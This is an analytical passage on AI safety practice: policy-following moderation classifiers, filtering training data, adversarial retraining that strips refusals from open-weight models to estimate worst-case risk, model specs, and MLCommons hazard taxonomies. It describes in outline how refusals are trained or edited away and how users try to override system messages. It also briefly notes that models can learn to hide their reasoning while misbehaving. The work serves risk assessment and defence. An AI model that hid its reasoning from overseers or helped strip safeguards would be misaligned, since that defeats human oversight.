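Some developers have tried to get the flexibility of gpt-oss-safeguard without the slow reasoning. CoPE, a nine-billion-parameter model from the company Zentropi, reads a policy and returns a 0 or 1 in under a fifth of a second. In *CoPE*, Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025) describe training it on contradictory examples. For each subject, they wrote a moderate policy and four variants ranging from very permissive to very strict, and for some subjects they made further versions by removing individual definitions. The same post could therefore violate one policy and be acceptable under another. A model that had only learned what hate speech usually looks like would get many of these examples wrong, so CoPE had to use the policy.

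This only works if each policy gives clear answers. To check, Chakrabarti and colleagues had a language model reword each policy without changing its meaning, and had an automated system label the same posts under both wordings. They reviewed the posts where the labels differed, clarified the policy, and repeated the process until the two sets of labels agreed with an F1 above 0.9. Anyone who plans to publish a policy could use this procedure, whichever classifier they release with it.

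On its developers' own hate-speech test, CoPE had an F1 of 91%, against 87% for GPT-4o and 74% for Llama Guard 3. On Ethos, a public hate-speech test, the scores were much closer, at 84% for both CoPE and GPT-4o and 83% for Llama Guard 3. A fixed classifier like Llama Guard 3 can evidently do well when someone else's definition is close to its own. CoPE was weaker on harassment, at 73%, and its developers tested it only in English.

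Zentropi has since released a second version, *CoPE-B-A4B*, which accepts up to 256,000 tokens at a time. ROOST, an organisation that develops open safety tools, added the model to its collection and emphasised its low running costs. Mistral's *Policy-based content moderation with Shieldstral* describes a three-billion-parameter model that checks text and images against a written policy and returns a continuous score, so the user can choose a threshold. NVIDIA also offers a customisable four-billion-parameter classifier.

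### Whether they follow an unfamiliar policy

OpenAI's published tests mostly used OpenAI's own policies, and a classifier can do well on those tests by recognising content that looks harmful. To find out whether a classifier follows the policy, a tester has to change the policy and see whether the answer changes.

Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, took conversations that broke one or more rules on a list and deleted just those rules, so that the correct answer became "safe". DynaGuard, a classifier designed to accept users' rules, switched to "safe" only 36% of the time. Qwen3-4B, a smaller general model, switched 64% of the time, and 82% when it reasoned first. Changing the order of the rules, which should make no difference, lowered DynaGuard's accuracy from about 82% to 74%. Li and colleagues then built their own classifier, LPG, which reasons in ten internal steps instead of writing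 its reasoning out. It ran about 11 times as fast as Qwen3-4B with reasoning and was more accurate than DynaGuard on their tests.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) tested LPG more strictly by replacing the violated rule with one that permitted the same conduct. LPG changed its verdict in only 7.1% of cases, even though it could identify the relevant rule's place in the list more than 90% of the time.

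They also built sets that pair two rules with two cases, making four combinations. For example, one rule might require a company to delete records within 90 days and the other might require it to keep them for at least 90 days, while one company deletes its records after 30 days and another after 400. Each company obeys one rule and breaks the other, so a classifier that looks only at the rule or only at the case can do no better than chance. LPG got all four combinations right in 1% of the sets, compared with 6.25% for random guessing. A general model with eight billion parameters did so in none of the sets when it had to answer immediately and in 74% when it could reason step by step.

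That last figure comes from only 40 sets and a single prompt, and Sadhu and colleagues did not test gpt-oss-safeguard. Still, it is consistent with the Qwen3-4B result and suggests that written reasoning is worth some of the extra computation. CoPE also answers in a single token, so running the same test on it would help show whether its training on contradictory examples solved the problem. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) uses a similar test for images, in which a classifier has to judge the same image correctly under two policies that require opposite decisions.

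gpt-oss-safeguard itself has had an independent test. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, wrote three policies for each of 1,000 conversations and asked models to name every rule that the conversation broke. The simplest policies had about 16 independent rules. The next level added exceptions and conditions, for about 29 rules in total, and the hardest expressed rules of this kind in invented terms that the policy defined. A model got credit only for the exact set of violated rules, usually five to seven of them.

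| Exact matches | Independent rules | With exceptions and conditions | With invented terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, whole policy | 38.6% | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b, one rule at a time | 46.5% | 42.3% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.5, whole policy | 54.0% | 35.3% | 12.9% |

This is a strict measure, and the policies were much longer than OpenAI recommends. A forum with two rules about cheating should get far better results. But the drop from 38.6% to 2.0% is a serious warning for anyone who plans to paste in a company's full rulebook, because real rulebooks are full of exceptions.

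Zhang and colleagues found that most of the loss disappeared when they asked about each rule separately and included the other parts of the policy that affected it. But with 29 rules, checking the 30,000 messages that pass the forum's filter would take about 870,000 requests, which would cancel most of the saving. A better plan is to keep the policy short and use ordinary software to check for exceptions where possible. For example, the forum's software already records whether a post is in the single-player section.

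### Shared definitions or a shared tool

A steward that wants people to agree on definitions has good reasons to release a classifier like Llama Guard. Companies that run the same version with the same settings get essentially the same labels, so they can compare results and pool examples. A small team gets a working filter without writing a policy. The classifier is also fast, and for hazards that most people define the same way, training on a large set of good labels will probably make it more accurate than a model that works from a written policy.

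The disadvantage is that much of the definition is hidden. Llama Guard's category descriptions are public, but the model learned its exact boundaries from a labeled dataset that Nandwana and colleagues list as closed. An outsider who disagrees with a decision can't look up the training examples that led to it.

gpt-oss-safeguard makes the user's definition visible, at least to the user, and lets people apply it to purposes that no general hazard list would cover. *PolicyGuard* (2026), for example, uses the smaller model to stop programmers from sending confidential data to coding assistants. Each organisation puts its own rules in a policy file, and the classifier checks every prompt against that file. Chakrabarti and colleagues argue that such models let regions and online communities keep different standards while sharing the same software, including small communities that could never afford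 to train a classifier. They acknowledge that a government could use the same software for censorship, and cite a Freedom House finding that laws in at least 21 countries require or encourage platforms to remove disfavoured speech with machine learning.

One reason to adopt Meta's categories was that they came with a trained classifier. A classifier that accepts any policy, such as gpt-oss-safeguard, largely removes that reason. It also makes someone else's definitions easier to try, because developers can copy a page of text instead of replacing a model. Policies will probably vary more at first, then converge somewhat on the well-written ones.

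OpenAI has already tried to encourage this. Its *Helping developers build safer AI experiences for teens* (March 2026) announced a set of policies for protecting teenagers, written as prompts for gpt-oss-safeguard. Developers can use them unchanged, or edit a rule that doesn't suit their product and show others exactly what they changed. Making and showing such an edit is much harder when the boundary exists only in a model's weights.

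Even so, two companies can use the same policy text and get different labels if their classifiers interpret it differently. A steward should therefore publish labelled examples, especially borderline ones, with every policy and say which model and settings it used to test them. For hazards with widely accepted definitions, it could also train a fast classifier on those examples and release it alongside the policy. Companies that accept the definition could run the fast classifier on its own, and the others could edit the policy and use it with a slower model.

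## Publishing safety choices made in training and release

Anyone who installs an open-weight model can leave out the classifier that came with it, but some safety decisions are built into the model. Before releasing the weights, the developer chooses what data to train the model on, what to train it to refuse, and how much to test it. Publishing these choices may persuade other developers to make the same ones. But they have to repeat the work on their own models instead of installing it as they would a classifier, so download counts don't show whether the practice has spread.

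### How to recognise copying

When two developers do the same thing, the second may have copied the first, or each may have thought of it independently. Dates, citations, shared details and stated reasons all help to tell which happened, though any of them can mislead.

Training a large model takes months, so a paper published just before a model's release can't have given the company the idea of filtering its data before training, though it could have influenced the last stages of training. A citation is good evidence that a company borrowed a practice if it credits the earlier work for the practice itself. A missing citation is weak evidence that it didn't, because launch announcements seldom have reference lists and a company may not want to credit a rival. Shared details are better evidence when they are unusual. Two developers who use the same word list or make the same mistake probably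 have a common source, but two who both remove text about dangerous viruses may have had the same obvious idea independently.

A developer's stated reasons can reveal that common source. In the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI says it put no direct pressure on the models' written reasoning to look acceptable, because its research had found that models under such pressure can learn to hide their thinking while still misbehaving. The card also mentions a position paper on the subject that OpenAI had joined along with other laboratories. If another of those laboratories makes the same choice, the joint paper would explain that choice at least as well as the influence of gpt-oss would.

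### Removing dangerous material from training data

Training a model to refuse dangerous questions leaves the dangerous knowledge in its weights, and anyone who has the weights can train the refusals away. Existing defences against this usually fail within several hundred steps of further training. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested whether a model would resist such retraining better if the dangerous material had never been in its training data. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text, and for some they first removed documents related to biological threats.

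Their filter had two stages, like the one for the games forum. A list of keywords flagged suspicious documents, and a small classifier then selected which of those to drop. More than 90% of documents passed the keyword stage, so the classifier used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the classifier and dropped every flagged document, which removed about 8% of the documents in the main stage of training and 9% in the final stage.

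O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a fairly harmless substitute for hazardous knowledge. The original questions are easy to game, since always picking the longest answer scores 46%, against 25% for random guessing. The researchers therefore removed the questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and they did not noticeably lose general knowledge.

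The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on 305 million tokens of biothreat-related text in 10,000 steps. The filtered models resisted this better than models protected by the best existing methods. The attack took about 17 hours on two Nvidia H200 processors, so computing costs would deter very few people. O'Brien and colleagues expect suitable training text to be the greater obstacle, because WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to produce.

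A filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example through a search tool. Circuit breaking, an existing method that disrupts a model's internal processing of a chosen subject, reduced this problem. But no combination of defences withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied it with documents. Filtering seems to work better on facts than on attitudes, since other researchers found that models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to attack.

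OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, the same month as *Deep Ignorance*. According to its model card, OpenAI filtered harmful material, especially about biosecurity, out of the training data, reusing filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, a companion study by OpenAI researchers (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), reports that the company also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, an OpenAI model that had received the full amount, after training both to stop refusing. gpt-oss was about as good at biology as its general ability would predict, so the halving had no clear effect. This doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because a model can still learn a lot from half the text, and the comparison mainly tested the halving, not the removal of the most hazardous documents.

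In October 2026, the Chinese company Moonshot AI removed material about hacking from the training of an open-weight model, which its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes as a further-trained version of Kimi K3. According to Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, Moonshot had noticed that the model was getting steadily better at exploiting software flaws as training went on. It traced this to security material in its general training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. It removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

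Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test in which the model has to turn a recently disclosed flaw in software such as the Linux kernel into a working attack. A version trained without the removal solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports scores on the same test of 33.3% for Kimi K3 and 85.7% for DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, a rival open model.

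The removal therefore doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%, but it cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over K3. It also moved K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's model to below it. That fits Moonshot's stated aim, reported in AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), of not extending the frontier of hacking ability by releasing weights. The weights were public by 5 November, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). Anyone can now try to train the missing skills back in, and Moonshot's comparison doesn't measure how quickly that would work.

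Moonshot's filtering probably had a smaller effect than the filtering in *Deep Ignorance* for two reasons. Moonshot removed data only from the later stages of training, after K3 had learned to program. And a model that programs well can work out a lot about hacking for itself, whereas it can't easily work out facts about a particular virus.

| | *Deep Ignorance* | gpt-oss | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
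| Subject | Biological threats | Weapons of mass destruction, especially biological | Hacking |
| Stage of training | From the start | From the start | Later stages |
| Measured effect | Chance-level answers on one test, with strong resistance to retraining | None clear from halving biology data | 90.5% down to 81% |
| What others can reuse | Filtering code and models | A general description | A general description and the size of the effect |

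All three developers targeted one dangerous subject and tried to preserve the useful skills around it. There is little evidence that any of them got the idea from another. OpenAI's filters came from GPT-4o, released in 2024, so OpenAI can't have taken them from *Deep Ignorance*. Wallace and colleagues cite that study, but only for the point that attackers can retrain open models.

Moonshot seems at least as likely to have come up with the idea independently as to have copied it. The company had 14 months to read both accounts, but Maier traces its decision to its own measurements and mentions no earlier developer. Regulation may also have played a part. A week before the launch, China proposed export controls on AI that generates malware, according to AsiaOne. Moonshot must have done most of the training before then, though it could have known the proposal was coming.

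Incomplete publication may be one reason the links are so weak. O'Brien and colleagues noted that several leading developers had mentioned filtering their data, but none had explained precisely what they removed, how much, or how they checked the result. Such an announcement gives a competing developer a reason to consider filtering its own data, but the developer has to work out the method again.

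### Retraining a model to see how dangerous it could become

Developers of open-weight models usually test whether the released version refuses harmful requests. These tests don't show what harm people could do by retraining the model. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to find out by making the model as dangerous as it could.

Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical skill, good data and a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They trained the larger gpt-oss model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought its refusal rate close to zero without harming its general ability. They then trained it further on biology, with access to a web browser, and separately on hacking exercises. OpenAI kept the retrained models private and described its methods only in outline, to avoid helping real attackers.

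OpenAI concluded that neither version reached "High" capability under its own safety framework, which in biology means giving novices meaningful help to create a known threat. The retrained model scored worse than OpenAI's o3 on all but one of the company's internal biology tests, where it scored one point higher. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High. The retrained model was good at answering written questions but worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures. In the hacking tests, neither it nor o3 could break into any of the five simulated networks without hints.

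OpenAI also asked whether the release would add to what people could already do with open models. The retrained gpt-oss matched or slightly beat the best open rival on three of the four main biology tests and clearly led on the fourth. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might add a small amount of biological risk without substantially advancing the frontier. They had not retrained the rival models, so the real difference may be smaller.

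Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing new models with existing ones. If each new model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every one passes the comparison while the total danger keeps rising. Moonshot's principle of staying behind the frontier has the same weakness, since its open models went from 33% to 81% on the hacking test in one generation without violating the principle. Developers who use such comparisons should therefore also set an absolute limit, as OpenAI did with its High threshold.

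OpenAI asked three outside reviewers to examine the method: METR, which evaluates AI models, SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, and the researcher Daniel Kang. They received a draft of the paper, non-public details of the training data and a one-hour session with the researchers. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they marked as highly urgent. For example, it added training data on fixing laboratory procedures and wrote a new test on that subject with material the model could not have seen online. It also began to report refusals separately from other failures, so that readers could tell whether a model had refused a task or was unable to do it.

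The model card explains why OpenAI rejected the other three urgent recommendations. One was to drop a test of laboratory procedures from the criteria for High capability, because the test covered real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI answered that removing it would leave a major gap. A developer who wants to repeat the assessment can learn as much from this exchange as from the changes OpenAI made. The card doesn't give reasons for rejecting the eight less urgent recommendations.

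Wallace and colleagues hoped that their approach would guide other open-weight releases. Casper and colleagues compared what open-weight developers report about their safeguards and found tests of deliberate tampering for only one model, gpt-oss. None of the developers mentioned training a model to resist tampering.

A later release comes closer. *Apertus 1.5* (2026), the technical report on a family of fully open multilingual models, describes making a version of each candidate model with its refusals removed and giving outside evaluators access to it. The team removed the refusals through "abliteration", a direct edit to the model, citing a 2024 paper by Arditi and colleagues. This resembles the first half of OpenAI's procedure, but it doesn't train the model in any dangerous skill, so it measures what the model can already do but not what an attacker could add through training. The different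 method and source suggest that the team did not simply copy OpenAI.

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites the biology results from OpenAI's study as evidence that open-weight models have come much closer to the best closed ones. Few developers could repeat the study's full procedure, because OpenAI used its internal training system and biology data that experts had helped to create, and published neither. Removing refusals takes far fewer resources, which may be why that part appeared elsewhere first. An independent institute could do the more demanding part for several developers and apply the same procedure to each, which would also avoid comparing a retrained model with unmodified ones. Governments could also require the procedure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a debate over whether some open-weight models should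 face stricter testing before release.

### Publishing the rules for a model's behaviour

Some developers publish the rules they want a model to follow in conversation, such as when to refuse and whose instructions take priority. OpenAI issued the first version of its Model Spec in May 2024 and has revised it several times since. Anthropic published a list of principles for its Claude models in 2023, and in January 2026 it published a much longer constitution that explains the reasons behind them. OpenAI has invited comments through an online form and compared the Model Spec with the views of more than 1,000 members of the public. Anthropic consulted outside experts and its own Claude models.

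Copying is easier to establish for written rules, because authors can label what they have borrowed. Anthropic credited some of the principles in its 2023 list to the rules that DeepMind had written for Sparrow, an experimental chatbot, and others to Apple's terms of service and the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. In 2024, researchers at Hugging Face, which runs the main site for sharing open models, used Anthropic's method and principles to train an open-weight model from Mistral, and credited Anthropic. They then trained the model again, and this time kept the method but replaced the principles with ones in the style of xAI's chatbot Grok.

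OpenAI placed the Model Spec in the public domain in February 2025, and Anthropic did the same with its 2026 constitution. Other developers can reuse either text without asking permission or giving credit. This makes adoption easier but also harder to detect, because a company could train a model on part of the Model Spec and never mention it. An organization that wants to track who uses its rules could choose a licence that requires attribution, or ask developers to name the version they started from.

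Releasing a model can also spread its developer's rules to people who have never read them. OpenAI trained gpt-oss to give the system message priority over the developer's instructions, and the developer's instructions priority over the user's. The Model Spec contains a similar ranking. Anyone who builds a product on gpt-oss starts with this ranking, much as users of Llama Guard start with Meta's categories. But the model doesn't always follow it. In one OpenAI test where users tried to override a system message, gpt-oss-120b kept following the system message 78% of the time, compared with 92% for o4-mini. Developers who build on the model can also remove the ranking through further training.

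### Whether developers publish only what suits them

Developers may publish the choices that make them look responsible and keep quiet about the rest. Most releases come with very little information. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and September 2026. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 had a published model-specific safety result, and only nine had one by launch day. The companies may have run other tests privately, and the count was not limited to open-weight models.

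*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and found safety-specific fields in the documents of 75.2%. The study searched for safety-related keywords, which can appear in a document that reports no safety tests. Popular models may also have better documentation than the rest. The share of open-weight releases that report a safety test is therefore probably well below three quarters.

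Selective publication also means that published worst-case assessments will tend to be reassuring, even if every developer is honest about its own model. If OpenAI had found that a retrained gpt-oss was highly dangerous, it would presumably have cancelled the release and might never have published the study. Someone who reads ten published assessments can't conclude that open models are generally safe to release, because companies may have kept alarming results private.

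The developers discussed here did publish some unflattering results. Wallace and colleagues reported that halving the biology data had no clear effect. The gpt-oss model card shows that the larger model answered 78% of the questions in a factual knowledge test incorrectly. O'Brien and colleagues described a failed attempt to protect a model by teaching it false biology. Moonshot disclosed that its model still succeeded at 81% of the hacking tasks after the removal.

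Maier suggests asking other developers for the same with-and-without comparison that Moonshot published. This is sensible, and the comparison would be more informative if developers committed to it before they knew the results. They would need to name the test in advance, publish both scores whatever the results, and repeat the test after trying to retrain the missing skill. If outsiders could also run the test, other developers could check whether the filtering worked before deciding to copy it.

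## Writing hazard categories that others can use

Adopting another organisation's hazard categories takes much less work than repeating its training choices. But outsiders have to be able to apply the categories as intended, and companies with different products have to find them acceptable. MLCommons, a non-profit consortium that grew out of a project for measuring how fast computers run AI models, has published a list designed to meet both conditions.

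### The first draft

MLCommons formed a working group on AI safety in late 2023 and released a trial benchmark, version 0.5, in April 2024. Vidgen, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Introducing v0.5 of the AI Safety Benchmark from MLCommons*, describe how a few of them drafted its hazard taxonomy over ten weeks. Members of the working group commented at weekly meetings, which typically drew more than 100 people. The drafters also interviewed 12 civil society experts from outside the group and reviewed more than 25 existing taxonomies. They refined the definitions by writing test prompts for them, which is a good way to find overlaps and gaps between categories.

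To qualify, a hazard had to involve an activity that most countries treat as illegal, or pose an especially serious risk to society (such as election misinformation) or to individuals (such as the release of private information). Thirteen categories qualified, and the trial benchmark tested seven. Each of the seven had exclusions and a rule for overlaps. For example, a response that helps someone make nerve gas belongs under indiscriminate weapons, while one that encourages its use belongs under violent crimes.

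Ten weeks is very fast compared with the roughly two years the IETF took on an average standard. But a small team did most of the writing, and MLCommons didn't ask anyone to adopt the result. It released version 0.5 to get comments and warned people not to judge a model's safety by it. In this respect the release resembled an IETF experiment more than an IETF standard.

Vidgen and colleagues also compared the seven tested categories with 17 widely used taxonomies, though their counts cover only 16. Four taxonomies had a counterpart for every category, seven were missing one category, and five were missing between two and five. This suggests that people who write taxonomies mostly worry about the same subjects. It is weaker evidence that they agree on definitions, because the comparison accepted loose matches. "General harm" counted as a match for suicide and self-harm, and the first Llama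 Guard's "criminal planning" counted towards five of the seven categories.

### The twelve categories

The full benchmark followed under the name AILuminate. *AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger and colleagues, 2025) reports that anyone could join the working group, though most members were researchers and engineers. Volunteers led eight workstreams and decided design questions, such as which hazards to include, by consensus with the rest of the group. Contractors made most of the business and infrastructure decisions. The working group merged the elections category into specialised advice, which left 12 hazard categories in three groups.

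| Group | What the group covers | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Physical | Content that could lead to bodily harm | Violent crimes, sex-related crimes, child sexual exploitation, suicide and self-harm, indiscriminate weapons |
| Nonphysical | Content that could lead to crime or to other personal or social harm | Nonviolent crimes, hate, privacy, defamation, intellectual property |
| Contextual | Content that is harmful only in some settings | Sexual content, specialised advice (electoral, financial, medical and legal) |

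Each definition describes acceptable and unacceptable responses. Under violent crimes, an acceptable response "may describe or contain information about violent crimes", while an unacceptable one will "enable, encourage, or endorse" them. A model could therefore explain how the police caught a poisoner, but not advise someone on poisoning a neighbour.

The guidance also covers borderline cases. A chatbot may give general information that anyone could look up, unless the user has shown malicious intent. It may not assemble such information into a plan for a crime. A character in a story may encourage a robbery even though the chatbot itself may not. If a response is truly ambiguous, annotators (the people who label examples) should lean towards calling it benign.

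Annotators decide only whether a response violates any category and don't have to choose which one. If a response praises an attack on a religious minority, one annotator may think of violent crimes and another of hate, but both will mark it as unacceptable. This makes agreement easier but the results for each hazard less precise. AILuminate assigns a bad response to the category of the prompt that produced it, so if a prompt about defamation leads to advice on fraud, the response counts against the model's defamation grade.

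### Categories that users can switch off

The working group intended the ten physical and nonphysical categories as a minimum for all models everywhere. Users may leave out the two contextual categories if they don't fit the application. For example, a publisher of erotic fiction can omit the sexual content category, while the maker of a children's homework helper would keep it.

Letting developers omit a category helps because each will keep using shared definitions only if they are worth more to it than its own. Suppose sharing all 12 categories is worth 4 points to the publisher and keeping its own rules is worth 5, of which 4 come from sexual content. The publisher will reject the full list. If it can omit sexual content, sharing the other 11 might still be worth 3.5, while its own rules on those are worth only 1, so it will join. Both companies can then use the same test prompts for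 those 11 categories and compare their grades on each, although their overall grades will no longer be comparable.

Letting users switch categories off only works if the categories match the points on which people disagree. AILuminate puts medical and electoral advice in one category, specialised advice, so a company that drops it from a chatbot for doctors also loses the rule on voting information. Version 0.5 listed elections separately and would have avoided this problem. A steward should probably split a contextual category wherever a typical user would want to drop only part of it, even if this makes the list longer.

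### Who has adopted the list

AIwire's *MLCommons Announces AI Safety v0.5 Proof of Concept* (2024) describes how MLCommons adapted the first Llama Guard from Meta's own categories to the new taxonomy and used it to judge responses in the version 0.5 trial. Meta employees also helped write that version. Meta then optimised Llama Guard 2 for the MLCommons policy, and Llama Guard 3 and 4 use the 13 category names from version 0.5.

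Llama Guard 4 adds a fourteenth category, Code Interpreter Abuse. NVIDIA's *Llama-Guard-4-12B Overview* defines this as attempts to misuse a tool that runs code, such as by overloading a system or escaping the restricted environment where the code runs. MLCommons wrote its list for ordinary chatbots, so a developer whose model can run programs can reasonably add this kind of hazard.

Meta released Llama Guard 4 in April 2025, after AILuminate 1.0 came out, but kept the 13 categories from an earlier version of the MLCommons list. A company that filters its chatbot with Llama Guard 4 and tests it with AILuminate is therefore using two versions of that list. Anyone who says a product follows the MLCommons taxonomy should name the version.

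Some testing tools and guides also use the list. The software company Akka uses AILuminate 1.1 as the main taxonomy in its tool for attacking and testing AI systems. But Akka's *Hazard reference* includes defamation in its short description of nonviolent crimes, whereas MLCommons treats it as a separate hazard. The AI Alliance presents the 12 categories to developers in its safety guide.

Many other classifiers, including ShieldGemma and HaloGuard, use different lists. The large hosted services also have their own schemes, which *LIONGUARD 2* (Tan, Chua and colleagues, 2025) compares in a set of tables. Microsoft's Azure service has four categories, Google's Model Armor has a different four, Amazon's Bedrock has five, and OpenAI's moderation service has 13 that don't match the MLCommons ones. Meta said it left competitors out of its published results for Llama Guard 4 because their classifiers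 typically follow other policies. The MLCommons names have spread mainly through Meta's own classifiers and through tools for testing chatbots.

MLCommons has since mostly extended the benchmark rather than revised its list of hazard categories. Version 1.1 added French in February 2025, according to insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases AILuminate LLM v1.1 with French Language Capabilities* (2025). By late 2025, MLCommons also offered safety tests in Chinese, still with 12 categories. *MLCommons catalogues 25 privacy risks posed by AI agents* (Rijo, 2026) reports on a separate draft taxonomy for AI systems that act on a user's behalf. The taxonomy has five domains and a six-stage scheme for grading incidents, and MLCommons plans to build benchmarks on it in 2027.

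MLCommons also takes part in the joint AI committee of two international standards bodies, ISO and IEC. After a committee meeting in Sydney, it announced that two standards on AI testing, ISO/IEC 42119-2 and 42119-3, cite its benchmarks as examples. It was also contributing to a standard on what makes a good benchmark and to guidance on managing AI systems, but it did not mention submitting the hazard taxonomy itself. A standard that cites AILuminate as an example of testing does not require anyone to use the benchmark's definitions of harm.

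### Medical advice without a disclaimer

Suppose a healthy adult with a headache asks a chatbot how much paracetamol to take. The chatbot says she can take one gram every four to six hours, up to four grams a day. This is the usual advice for adults, but the chatbot doesn't tell her to read the packet or ask a pharmacist.

Under AILuminate's rules, a response is unacceptable if it gives medical advice without a disclaimer. Adding a sentence that suggests the user consult a pharmacist makes it acceptable. Annotators must not consider whether the advice is correct, so a chatbot could recommend twice the safe dose of a drug and still pass this rule if it included the disclaimer.

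Llama Guard 4's written definition prohibits specialised medical advice and makes no exception for disclaimers. Read literally, it covers all three answers, though the classifier may have learned a narrower rule from its training examples.

LionGuard 2, a classifier from Singapore's government technology agency, has six categories: hateful, sexual, self-harm, insults, violence and other misconduct. It has no category for medical advice.

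| Response | AILuminate 1.0 | Llama Guard 4, as written | LionGuard 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct dose, no disclaimer | Violation | Violation | Not covered |
| Correct dose, with disclaimer | Allowed | Violation | Not covered |
| Twice the safe dose, with disclaimer | Allowed | Violation | Not covered |

AILuminate's disclaimer rule is practical because annotators without medical training can see whether a disclaimer is present, but they often can't tell whether a dose is safe. They will probably agree more often as a result, but the presence of a disclaimer has little to do with whether the patient comes to harm. Ghosh and colleagues list inaccurate medical advice among the hazards that the benchmark doesn't test. A health company should keep the disclaimer rule only as a supplement and have clinicians write a separate accuracy rule and label responses under it.

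The hazard lists in AILuminate 1.0 and Llama Guard 4 can classify the same answer about voting in opposite ways. If a chatbot correctly tells a user when the polls close but adds no disclaimer or link to an official source, the answer violates AILuminate 1.0 but not Llama Guard 4's elections category, which prohibits only incorrect information. If the chatbot gives the wrong closing time but advises the user to check it, AILuminate allows the answer and Llama Guard 4's definition prohibits it.

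### Translating one list into another

If two organisations won't adopt the same list, they can try to translate between their lists. Tan and colleagues did this to compare LionGuard 2 with other classifiers. Their tables assign each category in the other systems to one or more LionGuard 2 categories, some of which have two severity levels. The entries for Llama Guard 3 show that such a translation can lose information.

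| Llama Guard 3 | LionGuard 2 | Information lost |
|---|---|---|
| Child sexual exploitation | Sexual (level 2) and misconduct (level 2) | The difference from sex-related crimes, which have the same entry |
| Indiscriminate weapons | Violence and misconduct (level 2) | The difference from violent crimes, which have the same entry |
| Defamation | Insults | Whether the statement is a false factual claim |
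| Specialised advice, privacy, intellectual property, elections | None | The whole category |

The mapping reduces thirteen categories to seven and leaves four without a counterpart. Tan and colleagues don't count predictions in those four, so a classifier that correctly flags a leaked bank password under privacy gets no credit.

A company that had not kept the original labels would have to relabel its examples to separate child sexual exploitation from other sex-related crimes again. The translation of OpenAI's list has a similar problem, because sexual content involving minors and ordinary sexual content both become "sexual" at either level.

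Similar names can also be misleading. BeaverTails, a public set of labelled conversations, has a category called "Hate Speech, Offensive Language", which Tan and colleagues map to insults. They map its category for discrimination and stereotypes to hateful content, while they map the promotion of social stereotypes in SORRY-Bench, another test set, to insults. Each choice may suit the examples in its test set, but someone comparing results for hateful content across the two sets would be comparing different things.

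Information is also lost in the other direction. For example, LionGuard flags strong profanity about a long queue as socially unacceptable, and no Llama Guard category covers that. Anyone who publishes a translation table should therefore state whether each match is exact, broader or narrower. They should also have people label the same sample of texts under both lists, because most of these differences can't be seen from the category names alone.

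The tables match Llama Guard's hate category with LionGuard's hateful category, but the two protect different traits. Llama Guard 4's definition covers sexual orientation, while LionGuard's labelling instructions state that sexuality is not a protected trait in Singapore. Abuse of gay people for being gay is therefore hate under the first and an insult under the second. LionGuard's instructions protect age and marital status, which Llama Guard 4's definition omits. Better wording would not remove the disagreement, because Tan and colleagues based their list of protected traits on Singapore's constitution and fair employment guidelines.

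### Whose judgments the list contains

Critics can object that MLCommons is exporting one set of cultural and legal judgments as a common standard. Its own accounts support much of this. Researchers and engineers made up most of the working group. Ghosh and colleagues report that the team was global and multilingual but wrote the guidelines in American English and followed US cultural norms. They also acknowledge that the process lacked a public comment period, a common step in writing global policies. Version 0.5 took its idea of protected groups partly from American anti-discrimination law.

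Domino and Weedon (2026) argue in *Who Is AI Risk For?* that technical vocabulary makes a list of risks look objective when people have chosen what to name and measure, and that this can push questions of rights and remedies aside. They do not discuss MLCommons, but AILuminate's omission of social bias may be an example. Ghosh and colleagues call bias a challenging hazard and describe a study of how to test for it, but that study began with gender stereotypes from English-speaking American settings. Until a hazard is on the list, developers who rely on the list have less reason to collect examples of it or train a classifier to detect it.

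MLCommons replies that the core is only a minimum. It expects some providers to be stricter, and it lets users switch off the contextual categories. This is a good answer for countries and companies that want to prohibit more. For example, LionGuard can flag insults that AILuminate permits and still be consistent with the core. The answer is also convincing for child sexual exploitation and weapons of mass destruction, where laws around the world largely agree.

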